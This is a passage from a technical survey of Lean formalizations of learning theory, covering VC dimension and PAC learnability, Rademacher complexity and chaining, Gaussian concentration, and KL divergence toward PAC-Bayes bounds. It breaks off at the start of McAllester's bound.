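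For the converse, suppose that the VC dimension is infinite and a learner sees *m* examples. Choose 2*m* points that H shatters, draw instances uniformly from them, and label the points by fair coin tosses. At least *m* points do not appear in the sample, and the learner gets each of those wrong with probability 1/2, so its expected error is at least 1/4. Some fixed labelling therefore also gives an expected error of at least 1/4, and a member of H produces that labelling because H shatters the points. Since the error is never more than 1, it exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. No sample size is therefore enough for ε = 1/8 and δ below 1/7.

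Arguments of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. Gupta's project originally included a false one, which stated that the class of all functions on a finite domain is not PAC learnable. According to notes in the Formal Learning Theory Kernel, a learner can memorize a finite domain given enough examples. The corrected theorem requires an infinite domain.

| Step | What Mathlib supplies | What Gupta's project adds |
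|---|---|---|
| Sauer–Shelah | Shattering, VC dimension and the lemma, for finite families | Infinite classes, the growth function, a translation to finite families |
| Symmetrization | Product measures, the tail bound for sums of independent sub-Gaussian variables | The ghost-sample and swapping arguments, a measurability condition |
| Uniform convergence | Inequalities for the exponential function | The definition, and the calculation of a sufficient sample size |
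| ERM | General real analysis | Learners, both kinds of error, ERM |
| Lower bound | Finite sums and general measure theory | The hard distribution and the counting argument |

### What the Lean theorem states

The Lean version, `fundamental_theorem`, joins five statements. Three say that finite VC dimension is equivalent to PAC learnability, to a growth function with the Sauer–Shelah bound, and to a Rademacher complexity that tends to 0 uniformly over all distributions. (Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels.)

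Finite VC dimension is also equivalent to having a compression scheme of bounded size. Such a scheme keeps a bounded number of examples from each sample, here with some extra information, and reconstructs from them a hypothesis that fits the whole sample. Gupta formalized Moran and Yehudayoff's theorem that every class of finite VC dimension *d* has a scheme of size exponential in *d*. The conjecture that a size proportional to *d* is enough was still open when Gupta wrote.

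The remaining statement is a one-way implication about sample sizes. Agnostic learnability appears in the project's informal theorem but in none of the five parts. By November 2026, FormalSLT had VC-dimension bounds on how much the error of empirical risk minimization (ERM) exceeds the lowest error in the class. Such bounds are the main ingredient of an agnostic result.

The informal and formal versions also differ in their rates. The text in Formal Learning Theory Kernel's *The VC Characterization* says that a number of examples proportional to (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε is enough. The bound in MIT's notes has an additional factor of log(1/ε) on *d*, which Steve Hanneke showed in 2016 to be avoidable. The Lean theorem says only that a sufficient sample size exists. Its value comes from a lemma inside the proof, `growth_exp_le_delta` in FLT_Proofs, which requires

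*m* ≥ (16e(*d* + 1)/ε²)^(*d* + 1) / δ.

This bound is exponential in *d* and grows with 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). For intervals with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 44 trillion examples, whereas the direct argument needed 72. Most of the excess comes from the final calculation. Solving the symmetrization inequality numerically for the same values gives about 19,900 examples, so a sharper lemma could greatly improve the result without any new probability theory.

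The lower bound is also weaker in Lean. In the pen-and-paper version, every learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to *d*/ε. The comment on `pac_lower_bound` in the Formal Learning Theory Kernel gives (*d* − 1)/(64ε), but the theorem below it proves only (*d* − 1)/2, rounded up, which does not grow as ε shrinks. The weaker bounds do not affect the equivalence between learnability and finite VC dimension, but they matter to someone who wants to import a usable sample size.

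### Measurable hypotheses, unmeasurable events

Symmetrization uses the probability that, for some hypothesis in H, the errors on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. If H is infinite, this event can be non-measurable even when every hypothesis is measurable. Krapp and Wirth examined the standard proofs in 2024 and, according to Gupta, required the event to be a Borel set. Gupta assumes only that it differs from a measurable set by a set of probability 0, which is enough for the proof because the event still has a well-defined probability.

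The Formal Learning Theory Kernel shows that the new condition is strictly weaker by using the functions from the earlier example of a non-measurable supremum. The class H contains the zero function and, for each point *a* in a set A of real numbers, the function that is 1 only at *a*. Its VC dimension is at most 1. Suppose the target is the zero function, the real sample is a single point *x*, and the ghost sample is a single point *y*. Then some hypothesis in H is wrong on *y* and right on *x* exactly when *y* is in A and *x* ≠ *y*.

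If A is analytic (the image of a Borel set under a Borel function) but not Borel, then the event is not Borel either. But by a theorem of Choquet, every analytic set differs from a Borel set by a set of probability 0, so Gupta's condition holds. The Lean proof of Choquet's theorem takes 416 lines and does not depend on learning theory, so it could be useful in Mathlib.

The project's front page describes this result as "correcting Krapp-Wirth 2024", but its longer text says that their paper is correct. The result is better described as a generalization. The longer text also says that the two conditions agree for every class with a Borel parameterization, in which points of a well-behaved space specify the hypotheses measurably. Gupta's example contradicts this. A is the image of a Borel function *f*, so letting each parameter θ specify the hypothesis that is 1 only at *f*(θ) gives the class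 such a parameterization.

Another assumption, which could matter more in practice, is in the FLT_Proofs uniform convergence theorem, `vcdim_finite_imp_uc'`. It requires every function from X to {0, 1} to be measurable, including those outside H. This holds for the natural numbers if every subset counts as measurable. It fails for the real line with its Borel sets, so the theorem does not cover even intervals there. `fundamental_theorem` instead has a condition named `MeasurableConceptClass`. Gupta's proof that online learnability implies PAC learnability assumes no other measurability condition, yet it applies a companion theorem that requires every such function to be measurable. This suggests that `MeasurableConceptClass` includes the same requirement, which users should check before they apply `fundamental_theorem` to real-valued data.

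### Online and Gold-style learning

The Formal Learning Theory Kernel also covers two kinds of learning without a distribution. One is online learning, in which an adversary presents instances one at a time and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. A hypothesis class is online learnable if some learner makes at most a fixed number of mistakes on every sequence that fits a hypothesis in the class. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of instances in which every path of labels fits some hypothesis in the class. Gupta proves in Lean that a class is online learnable if and only if this dimension is finite.

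Thresholds on the numbers 1 to 1,023 have VC dimension 1 but Littlestone dimension 10. An adversary can force 10 mistakes by asking about the middle of the remaining range, declaring the prediction wrong, and repeating this in the half that is left. On all the natural numbers, the adversary can force any number of mistakes, so thresholds there are PAC learnable but not online learnable. Online learnability does imply PAC learnability under the project's measurability condition.

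In Gold's model, identification in the limit, the learner sees the elements of an unknown set one by one and revises its guess after each. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right set. Gold's theorem says that no learner can succeed on a class that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. To prove this, one shows the learner a finite part of the infinite set, repeating elements until it guesses exactly that part, then adds another element and continues. Every element of the infinite set eventually appears, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often. Gupta formalized this for countable domains. The class of all finite sets of natural numbers is learnable in Gold's model, since the learner can always guess the set it has seen so far, but the class is not PAC learnable because its VC dimension is infinite. The study of computable learners leads to the inductive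 inference of recursive functions, which is part of computability theory.

### More than two labels

The Formal Learning Theory Kernel mainly formalizes known mathematics, whereas *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents new theorems with about 4,500 lines of Lean. With more than two labels, the Natarajan dimension *d*_N and the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension *d*_DS replace the VC dimension. A class Natarajan-shatters a set of points if one can assign two labels to each point so that the class produces every combination of them. The DS dimension uses a weaker condition, requiring only a finite collection of labellings in which, for each labelling and each point, another labelling differs at that point alone. Therefore *d*_N is at most *d*_DS. A class is PAC learnable exactly when *d*_DS is finite.

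Let L be the lowest error in the class and *n* the number of examples. The error that a learner must accept on top of L is, up to logarithmic factors,

√(L · *d*_N/*n*) + *d*_DS/*n*.

Earlier work had settled the case L = 0 and the worst case over all L. The new rate falls as the best hypothesis improves.

The development has no `sorry` and adds no axioms, but its theorems take some earlier results as hypotheses. The upper bound combines three stages of learning. Li and colleagues proved a new compression theorem for the last stage in full, with explicit constants. The guarantees for the first two stages are hypotheses taken from earlier papers, and the final calculation that leads to the published rate exists only on paper. The lower bound is more complete. It assumes one earlier construction of suitable labellings on *d*_DS points, which the team supplied only for *d*_DS = 2. The formalization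 does not cover a later extension to learners that output several candidate labels. The abstract's description of the main theorems as "machine-checked" is therefore true only under these assumptions.

Formalizing the lower bound also strengthened it. The team found that L is the lowest error of any classifier, inside or outside the class, so the bound applies even to a learner that knows the class contains an optimal classifier.

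Li and colleagues wrote the learning theory from scratch. They state that Mathlib had no theory of shattering or VC dimension, but Mathlib's *Shattering families* already contained a finite version.

### Mathlib, Isabelle and Rocq

Gupta has proposed adding a small part of this work to Mathlib, the core library. *feat(Combinatorics/SetFamily): Assouad's dual VC bound* (Zetetic-Dhruv, 2026) bounds the VC dimension of the dual of a finite family, in which points and sets exchange roles. If the original family has VC dimension at most *d*, the dual has VC dimension at most 2^(*d* + 1) − 1. The proposal was still awaiting review on April 21, 2026. It builds on Mathlib's finite definition, so accepting it would not add infinite classes or PAC learnability to the library.

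In Isabelle's AFP, the definitions of shattering and VC dimension allow infinite families, but the Sauer–Shelah lemma assumes a finite set of points. A search in December 2026 found neither PAC learnability nor a no-free-lunch theorem for learning in the AFP. It found neither of these in Rocq, and no VC dimension there either. An Isabelle user would therefore start from the Sauer–Shelah lemma and the AFP's concentration inequalities, and a Rocq user would start from Hoeffding's inequality and the definition of shattering.

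## Rademacher complexity and chaining bounds

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs on a particular sample. It works for real-valued functions, whereas VC dimension applies only to yes-or-no predictions. VC dimension also does not depend on the data, so a bound based on it has to hold for the worst possible distribution. Sonoda and colleagues have a complete Lean proof that Rademacher complexity bounds the gap between training error and true error, and Zhang and colleagues have formalized sharper tools for regression. Both projects are separate from Mathlib, which by late 2026 had the covering numbers that such proofs use, but apparently not the bounds themselves.

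### Matching random signs

Let F be a class of real-valued functions and S a sample x₁, …, xₙ. Toss a fair coin for each point to get signs s₁, …, sₙ, each +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F on S is

Rad(F, S) = E[ sup over *f* in F of |s₁*f*(x₁) + … + sₙ*f*(xₙ)| / *n* ].

The expectation is over the signs alone, so the Lean definition is an ordinary average over all 2ⁿ sign patterns. The expected Rademacher complexity, Radₙ(F), is the average of Rad(F, S) over samples of *n* independent draws.

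For example, let F contain the constant functions +1 and −1, and let the sample have two points. The two random signs agree with probability 1/2, and the supremum is then 1. Otherwise they cancel and the supremum is 0, so the complexity is 1/2. On *n* points the complexity is about 0.8/√*n*, which approaches 0 as the sample grows. A class that produces every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1, however large the sample.

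Some authors leave out the absolute value. If F contains only the constant +1, the definition above gives 1/2 on two points, but the one-sided version gives 0 because positive and negative sums cancel. Sonoda and colleagues define both versions and prove lemmas for moving between them.

Rademacher complexity can give a much better bound than VC dimension when the distribution is simple. The class of all functions from the real line to {−1, 1} has infinite VC dimension, so the VC bound is useless. But if the distribution puts all its probability on one point, every function in the class is constant on the sample, and the Rademacher complexity is about 0.8/√*n*.

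### From signs to a generalization bound

The uniform deviation of a sample is the largest gap, over all functions in F, between a function's average on the sample and its true mean. In regression, the functions are losses, such as each predictor's squared error, so the gap is between training error and true error. The formal proof assumes that every function in F has values between −*b* and *b*, and it has two steps.

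1. Replace each true mean with the average on a ghost sample, which can only increase the expected supremum, and swap pairs of points at random, as in the VC proof. Each swap flips a sign, so the result is a sum with random signs. The triangle inequality splits it into one part for each sample, and the expected uniform deviation is at most 2Radₙ(F).
2. Changing one data point changes the uniform deviation by at most 2*b*/*n*, so McDiarmid's inequality limits how far it rises above its mean.

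Together these give

P(uniform deviation ≥ 2Radₙ(F) + ε) ≤ exp(−*n*ε²/(2*b*²)).

Equivalently, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function's gap is at most 2Radₙ(F) + *b*√(2 ln(1/δ)/*n*). This argument works for real-valued functions because, unlike the VC proof, it does not count labellings.

In Lean, the sample consists of the *n* coordinates of a product space, so the draws are independent by construction. McDiarmid's inequality takes independence as a hypothesis. Sonoda and colleagues could not find a proof in Mathlib that the coordinates are independent, so they wrote one.

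The theorem covers an uncountable class only if its functions vary continuously with a parameter in a separable, first-countable space (one where each point has a countable base of neighbourhoods). Linear predictors meet these conditions. Thresholds on the real line do not meet them under the usual topology, because the label of *x* jumps when the threshold passes *x*. A user can avoid the problem by giving the thresholds the topology generated by half-open intervals [*a*, *b*), in which the label varies continuously.

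### Linear predictors and finite classes

A linear predictor maps *x* to the inner product ⟨*w*, *x*⟩ for some weight vector *w*. If the weight vectors have Euclidean length at most W and the data points have length at most X, the formalized bound is

Rad(F, S) ≤ XW/√*n*.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the supremum is at most W/*n* times the length of s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ. Squaring that length and averaging over the signs eliminates the cross terms and leaves at most *n*X². The dimension *d* does not appear in the bound, whereas linear classifiers through the origin have VC dimension *d*.

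The other bound is for weights whose absolute values sum to at most W and data whose coordinates are at most X∞ in absolute value:

Rad(F, S) ≤ X∞W√(2 ln(2*d*))/√*n*.

A linear function of such weights is largest at a corner, where one weight is ±W and the rest are 0, so only 2*d* predictors matter. Massart's lemma, which bounds the expected maximum of finitely many signed sums, then gives the logarithm in the bound. With 10,000 samples, 10,000 coordinates between −1 and 1, and W = 1, this bound is about 0.045. The Euclidean bound also applies, but X can be as large as 100, so that bound gives only the trivial value 1.

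Both bounds hold for every sample, so they also hold for the expected complexity. They bound the complexity of the predictions, but a generalization bound for regression needs the complexity of the losses. If the loss is Lipschitz, a contraction inequality bounds the complexity of the losses by a constant times that of the predictions. Sonoda and colleagues list contraction inequalities as future work, so users of their project have to supply one before deriving an error bound for linear regression.

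Earlier work in Rocq avoided most of these difficulties by restricting the class. As Sonoda and colleagues describe it, Bagnall and Stewart's *Certifying the True Error* (2019) applied Hoeffding's inequality to each member of a finite class and added up the failure probabilities. The number of samples required then grows with the logarithm of the class size. Bagnall and Stewart used the result to certify small neural networks, whose parameters had to come from a finite set. A network stored on a computer meets that condition, but the bound requires many samples. With 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each, there are 2^16,000 possible networks, and guaranteeing a gap below 0.05 with probability 0.95 takes about 2.2 million samples.

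The same survey lists a 2025 Isabelle AFP entry by Hirata that proves a no-free-lunch theorem for machine learning. The December 2026 search of the archive missed this entry.

### Covers at many scales

Massart's lemma applies only to finite classes, so to use it on an infinite class F, we approximate F by finitely many functions. The distance between *f* and *g* is the root mean square of *f*(x₁) − *g*(x₁), …, *f*(xₙ) − *g*(xₙ). An ε-cover of F is a set of functions such that every member of F is within ε of one of them. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover, and its logarithm is the metric entropy.

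If every function in F has root mean square at most *c* on the sample, a single cover bounds the one-sided complexity by ε + *c*√(2 ln N(ε)/*n*). This bound is loose because it treats all the functions in the cover as far apart, when many are close together.

Chaining uses covers with radii *c*, *c*/2, *c*/4 and so on. It approximates each function *f* by a sequence *f*₀, *f*₁, *f*₂, …, with one term from each cover, and writes *f* as *f*₀ + (*f*₁ − *f*₀) + (*f*₂ − *f*₁) + …. At radius *u* there are many differences, but each is only about *u* in size, so Massart's lemma bounds their contribution by a term of order *u*√(ln N(*u*)/*n*).

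The table shows how the contributions from each scale add up for a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions, whose covering number is at most (3/*u*)^*d* for *u* up to 1. It omits the common factor √(*d*/*n*).

| Radius *u* | Square root of the entropy bound, divided by √*d* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1/2 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| 1/4 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1/8 | 1.78 | 0.22 |
| 1/16 | 1.97 | 0.12 |

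As the covers get finer, the entropy rises, but the radius shrinks faster, and the contributions from all scales add up to about 2.6. The complexity is therefore at most a constant times √(*d*/*n*). Using a single cover would add a factor to the bound that grows like √(ln *n*).

Dudley's entropy integral replaces the sum with an integral. In Sonoda and colleagues' version, for any ε between 0 and *c*/2, the one-sided complexity is at most

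4ε + (12/√*n*) ∫ √(ln N(*u*)) d*u*, with *u* running from ε to *c*/2.

The term 4ε accounts for everything finer than ε. This cutoff keeps the bound useful when the integral down to 0 is infinite.

### From coin tosses to Gaussian noise

Zhang and colleagues formalized Dudley's theorem for sub-Gaussian processes, which include signed sums but also sums with Gaussian noise. A sub-Gaussian process is a family of random variables X_*t*, indexed by points of a metric space, in which each difference X_*s* − X_*t* is sub-Gaussian with parameter K²·dist(*s*, *t*)². For an index set of diameter at most D, the theorem states that

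E[sup X_*t*] ≤ 12√2 · K ∫ √(ln N(*u*)) d*u*, with *u* running from 0 to D.

The theorem also requires the process to be 0 at some point, to have continuous paths, and to have a finite entropy integral.

Two of the theorem's other hypotheses are needed because of the project's definitions. Unlike Mathlib's definition of a sub-Gaussian variable, the project's definition of a sub-Gaussian process doesn't include integrability, so the theorem assumes it separately. The project also assigns entropy 0 to a set with no finite cover. The theorem would be false for such sets, so it assumes that the index set is totally bounded (has a finite cover at every scale).

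Gaussian noise is unbounded, so McDiarmid's inequality does not apply to it. Zhang and colleagues instead proved Gaussian Lipschitz concentration. Let X be a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables, and let *f* change by at most L times the distance between its inputs. Then

P(|*f*(X) − E[*f*(X)]| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2exp(−*t*²/(2L²)).

The bound does not depend on the number of variables. For example, the length of X has L = 1, so it is within 3 of its mean with probability at least 97.7% in any dimension.

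The proof uses a different kind of entropy, Ent(*g*) = E[*g* ln *g*] − E[*g*] ln E[*g*] for a nonnegative function *g* of X. A logarithmic Sobolev inequality bounds Ent(*f*²) by 2E[‖∇*f*‖²]. Zhang and colleagues prove it for one Gaussian variable by applying the central limit theorem to a version for coin tosses. They extend it to *n* variables using the subadditivity of entropy, which bounds the entropy of a function of independent variables by a sum over the variables. Applying the inequality to exp(λ*f*/2) shows that *f*(X) minus its mean is sub-Gaussian with parameter L², and the tail bound follows. Since a Lipschitz function may not be differentiable everywhere, they first prove this for smooth approximations.

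According to Zhang and colleagues, Lean 4 had none of the main results in this chain, including the Efron–Stein inequality, the logarithmic Sobolev inequalities and the subadditivity of entropy. They also had to prove that smooth functions approximate less regular functions well enough, a step that textbooks often skip. The library has about 30,000 lines and more than 1,000 theorems and lemmas, with no `sorry` and no added axioms. People planned the proofs and supervised the AI agents for about 500 hours. Zhang and colleagues describe the project as built from scratch, although Sonoda and colleagues note that it began with a small amount of code from their project and from the central limit theorem project.

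### Localization and sparse regression

Error bounds based on the complexity of a whole function class are usually of order 1/√*n*. In regression the error often shrinks faster, because the fitted function ends up close to the true one and only the complexity of nearby functions matters.

Suppose yᵢ = *f**(xᵢ) + σwᵢ, where *f** is the true function, the xᵢ are fixed and the wᵢ are independent standard Gaussian variables. Let Δ be the difference between the least-squares fit and *f**. If *f** belongs to the class, the fit has squared error no higher than that of *f**, and expanding the squares gives

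‖Δ‖² ≤ (2σ/*n*)(w₁Δ(x₁) + … + wₙΔ(xₙ)),

where ‖Δ‖² is the mean of Δ(xᵢ)² over the sample. The localized complexity G(δ) is the expected supremum of |w₁*g*(x₁) + … + wₙ*g*(xₙ)|/*n* over differences *g* = *f* − *f** with ‖*g*‖ ≤ δ. If ‖Δ‖ is about δ, the inequality says that δ² is at most about 2σG(δ). Errors much larger than a critical radius δ*, where G(δ*) ≤ δ*²/(2σ), are therefore unlikely.

For every *t* ≥ δ*, the project's `master_error_bound` bounds the squared error ‖Δ‖² by 16*t*δ* with probability at least 1 − exp(−*nt*δ*/(2σ²)). The proof uses Gaussian Lipschitz concentration to show that the supremum is close to its mean with high probability. It assumes that the differences *f* − *f** form a star-shaped set, one that contains the segment from 0 to each of its members.

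For linear regression with a data matrix of rank *r*, G(δ) is at most δ√(*r*/*n*), so one can take δ* = 2σ√(*r*/*n*). With *t* = δ*, the squared error is at most 64σ²*r*/*n*, the expected 1/*n* rate, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*r*).

The Lean theorem for this case, `linear_minimax_rate_rank`, is much weaker as printed in the paper. It fixes the sample size, the dimension, the model and the estimator before asserting that constants C₁ and C₂ exist such that the error is at most C₁σ²*r*/*n* with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂*r*). The constants may therefore depend on everything in the problem, and a large enough C₁ always works, even for an estimator that ignores the data. The underlying argument should give universal constants, so stating them first would probably fix the theorem. In *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, Coretto avoided this problem by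 keeping two tail bounds for sparse regression as explicit hypotheses, since they would have been vacuous with constants of this kind. The problem does not affect `master_error_bound`, which has explicit constants.

In sparse regression the number of coefficients *d* can exceed *n*, but their absolute values sum to at most R. If each column of the data matrix has length at most √*n*, the covering number of this class at scale ε is at most (2*d* + 1)^*k*, where *k* is R²/ε² rounded up. In the proof, known as Maurey's argument, each vector of predictions is the mean of a random vector with only 2*d* + 1 possible values. The average of *k* independent copies has expected squared distance at most R²/*k* from that mean, so at least one such average is within ε of it. There are at most (2*d* + 1)^*k* of these averages. For *d* = 10,000, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bounds the metric entropy by about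 990, while the standard bound for a Euclidean ball in *d* dimensions is about 30,000.

Zhang and colleagues state that the resulting squared error is of order R√(ln *d*/*n*) for a fixed noise level, so it depends on *d* only logarithmically. Deriving this rate requires a separate estimate at the smallest scales, because Dudley's integral diverges at 0 with this covering bound alone. The paper's list of main results includes the covering bound but no theorem for the sparse rate, so a reader who needs that theorem would have to look for it in the code.

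The formal statements also list conditions that textbooks usually omit. `master_error_bound` assumes that certain suprema are integrable and finite, and that some difference *f* − *f** has norm exactly √(*t*δ*). Some of these conditions are necessary only because of Lean's convention that the supremum of an unbounded set of real numbers is 0. The norm condition can fail in ordinary cases, such as a bounded class when *t* is so large that no difference has that norm. The error bound is then obvious, but a user has to prove it separately.

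### What has reached Mathlib

Degenne and colleagues constructed Brownian motion using a proof based on covers and chaining, which they chose partly so that others could reuse the tools. Covers are now in Mathlib, where *Covering numbers* defines internal and external covering numbers. Only the internal number requires the centres of the balls to belong to the set. For the set {0, 1} on the real line and radius 1/2, the external number is 1, because a ball centred at 1/2 covers both points, while the internal number is 2.

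Sonoda and colleagues use internal covers, whose centres must lie in the set being covered, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow centres anywhere. The internal covering number at radius ε is at most the external covering number at ε/2, so a bound carries over from one project to the other after a change of radius.

Mathlib's *Covers in a metric space* also notes that the print edition of Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability*, a standard textbook, omits an assumption. The book uses finite covers to determine whether a set has compact closure, but its criterion requires closed balls in the space to be compact. Within the rational numbers, for instance, the rationals between 0 and 1 have finite covers at every scale, but their closure is not compact.

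Mathlib now also contains Hoeffding's lemma, part of the groundwork for Rademacher bounds. In October 2024 Kei Tsukamoto, one of Sonoda's co-authors, wrote on Zulip that a proof would follow once a preliminary inequality about variances had been merged.

The uniform laws seem to be missing from Mathlib. Coretto searched a February 2026 version and found no theory of empirical processes and no uniform law of large numbers. Coretto's notes on later changes, through October, add the central limit theorem but nothing on either topic. The gap affects fairly basic statistics. *KAPPA* (2026), which presents a system of language-model agents that uses Lean to check proofs in statistics papers, reports that its version of Mathlib lacked the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, under which the fraction of a sample at or below *t* converges to its true probability uniformly in *t*, with probability 1. The system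 therefore had to assume the theorem to verify a proposition in one paper.

The missing proof should be short if it imports Sonoda and colleagues' project. Thresholds produce only *n* + 1 labellings of *n* distinct points, so by Massart's lemma their Rademacher complexity tends to 0 as *n* grows. The exponential tail bound and the Borel–Cantelli lemma then give convergence with probability 1.

Users who want both sets of results in one place can try StatsMLlib. Its main theorems include `expectation_le_rademacher`, `dudley` and `master_error_bound`. These names match those in the two original projects, which suggests that StatsMLlib incorporates code from both. It has also been updated along with Mathlib, from version 4.33.0 to 4.35.0.

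## Entropy, KL divergence and PAC-Bayes bounds

A bound based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity depends on the whole class of predictors and is the same whichever one the learner picks, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound depends on the learner's choice. It uses a probability distribution over the predictors that is fixed before any data are seen, and it is tighter the closer the learner's final distribution is to that one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. By June 2026 Mathlib had KL divergence for general measures and its chain rule, but the PAC-Bayes bounds were in separate Lean projects.

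### Entropy and divergences

The Shannon entropy of a distribution P on a finite set is H(P) = −∑ P(*x*) ln P(*x*), where points of probability 0 contribute 0. It measures how uncertain a draw from P is. A distribution concentrated on one point has entropy 0, and the uniform distribution on N points has the largest possible entropy, ln N.

On a finite set, the KL divergence of Q from P is KL(Q‖P) = ∑ Q(*x*) ln(Q(*x*)/P(*x*)). It is not symmetric. If P is a fair coin and Q lands heads with probability 0.9, then KL(Q‖P) ≈ 0.37 and KL(P‖Q) ≈ 0.51.

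This formula fails for continuous distributions, where every point has probability 0. The general definition replaces the ratio with the Radon–Nikodym derivative, which exists when Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. This means that every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. The derivative is a nonnegative function *r* = dQ/dP whose integral over any event A, with respect to P, is Q(A). The divergence is then KL(Q‖P) = ∫ ln *r* dQ. If Q is not absolutely continuous, the divergence is ∞.

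An f-divergence replaces the logarithm with another function. For a convex *f* with *f*(1) = 0, the divergence is ∫ *f*(*r*) dP when *r* exists. Choosing *f*(*x*) = *x* ln *x* gives KL, and choosing *f*(*x*) = |*x* − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event.

### How Mathlib defines KL divergence

Mathlib's `klDiv` takes two measures on any measurable space and returns a value in [0, ∞]. According to the library's page *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the value is ∞ if absolute continuity fails or the log-likelihood ratio is not integrable. Otherwise it is the integral of that ratio plus a correction, which is the total mass of the second measure minus that of the first. The correction is 0 for probability measures, but without it the result could be negative for other finite measures. If μ is half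 of a probability measure ν, the integral is ½ ln ½ ≈ −0.35, and adding the correction of 0.5 gives a divergence of about 0.15.

Mathlib's corrected formula for KL divergence is the f-divergence for *f*(*x*) = *x* ln *x* + 1 − *x*. For probability measures, adding a multiple of *x* − 1 to *f* does not change the divergence. Mathlib uses this version because both *f* and its derivative are 0 at *x* = 1, which keeps the divergence nonnegative for all finite measures. As of June, the library's KL pages did not define f-divergences in general.

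Lean also cuts off the formula at 0 to fit the type [0, ∞], so `klDiv` is nonnegative by definition. A separate lemma proves Gibbs' inequality, which states that the formula is nonnegative even before the cut-off.

An infinite KL divergence can make a bound false when it is stated in real numbers, because Lean's standard conversion turns ∞ into 0. Pinsker's inequality, for example, bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2). Let P be a fair coin and Q a two-headed one. Their total variation distance is 1/2 and KL(P‖Q) is ∞, so after conversion the inequality would become 1/2 ≤ 0. *Binary KL and Pinsker's inequality*, from the separate Lean project zetesis-puremath, avoids this by assuming that the divergence is finite.

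### Finite alphabets or general measures

Many users only want finite sums. Srinivas (2025), in *Has Entropy been upstreamed to Mathlib*, needed basic facts about entropy on a finite set and hoped to avoid working with measure theory directly. Degenne replied that Mathlib had KL divergence but not entropy. The general definition of KL divergence covers the finite case, but the finite-sum formula needs a separate proof. CommunicationComplexity's *KL Divergence* proves that `klDiv` on a finite space equals the usual sum unless some point has positive mass under the first measure and none under the second.

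Augusto (2026), in *generic shannon entropy formalization mathlib4*, proposed defining the entropy of a discrete distribution as a sum of real numbers, possibly with infinitely many terms. Lean assigns 0 to such a sum when it diverges. A distribution on the integers from 2 upwards with probabilities proportional to 1/(*n* ln² *n*) has infinite entropy, but this definition would give it entropy 0. Augusto asked whether values in [0, ∞] would be better, which would fix this problem. Degenne pointed out that H(P) = ln N − KL(P‖uniform) for a distribution P on N points, so proofs about KL can be reused for entropy.

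It is unclear whether the proposal was merged. In October 2026, *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026), a Lean formalization of rate-distortion theory (the study of lossy compression), still used its own definition of finite entropy but took KL divergence from Mathlib. It defines the mutual information of X and Y as the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their separate distributions.

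Entropy has been available outside Mathlib for longer. The project that formalized the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in combinatorics, includes conditional entropy and a set of *Shannon entropy inequalities*. It defines conditioning on an event of probability 0 to give the zero measure. Degenne, who contributed to the project, also defined the entropy of a kernel as the average entropy of its output distributions. The *shannon-entropy* (2026) package, listed on Reservoir and released in March, formalizes Shannon's 1948 paper.

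### Chain rule and data processing

The chain rule splits the divergence between two distributions of a pair (X, Y) into the divergence between the distributions of X and the average divergence between the conditional distributions of Y given X. The divergence for *n* independent draws is therefore *n* times the divergence for one.

The average in this statement can be meaningless, because the divergence between the conditional distributions need not be a measurable function of X. Mathlib therefore compares only joint distributions. Let P·K be the joint distribution that results from drawing X from P and then Y from the kernel K. The theorem `klDiv_compProd_eq_add` states that, for any P and Q and any kernels K and L,

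KL(P·K‖Q·L) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(P·K‖P·L).

The last term compares two joint distributions with the same X, so it needs no average. The page *Chain rule for the Kullback-Leibler divergence* says this holds on all measurable spaces and lists the version with the average as still to do.

The data processing inequality states that applying the same random step to two distributions cannot increase their KL divergence. In February 2026, in Augusto's thread, Degenne wrote that Mathlib had neither this inequality nor the chain rule. A separate project, TestingLowerBounds, had three proofs of the inequality, but only one was free of `sorry`, and it did not work on every measurable space. The most direct proof needed Jensen's inequality for conditional expectations, which was not yet in Mathlib. Mathlib had the chain rule by April. Its June pages on KL did not list the data processing inequality, though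 it may be elsewhere in the library. The project zetesis-puremath has the special case in which the step's output is only whether some event happened, which is enough to prove Pinsker's inequality.

Isabelle's *Theory Information*, part of HOL-Probability, also defines KL divergence for general measures, with the base of the logarithm as a parameter. The divergence is a real number, so theorems need an integrability hypothesis where Mathlib's definition would return ∞. In HOL4, Mhamdi, Hasan and Tahar defined entropy and KL divergence using Radon–Nikodym derivatives in 2011. Rocq's InfoTheo library works mainly with finite alphabets and includes Shannon's source coding and channel coding theorems.

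### Changing the measure

In PAC-Bayes theory, the distribution P fixed in advance is called the prior. The posterior Q is any distribution over predictors that the learner chooses after seeing the data, and it need not come from Bayes' rule. The difficulty is that Q depends on the data, so it is hard to control averages over Q directly. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality turns them into averages over P. For any bounded function φ,

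E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(φ)].

If the divergence is infinite, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise let Z = E_P[exp(φ)], and let G be the distribution whose density with respect to P is exp(φ)/Z. The density of Q with respect to G is then *r* · Z · exp(−φ), where *r* = dQ/dP. Taking logarithms and averaging over Q gives

KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) + ln Z − E_Q[φ].

The left-hand side is nonnegative by Gibbs' inequality, which proves the claim. The identity, which *Information on trajectories* (2026) states for finite measures, also shows that equality holds exactly when Q = G.

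### McAllester's bound

Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1 and the sample has *n* independent examples. The proof has five steps.

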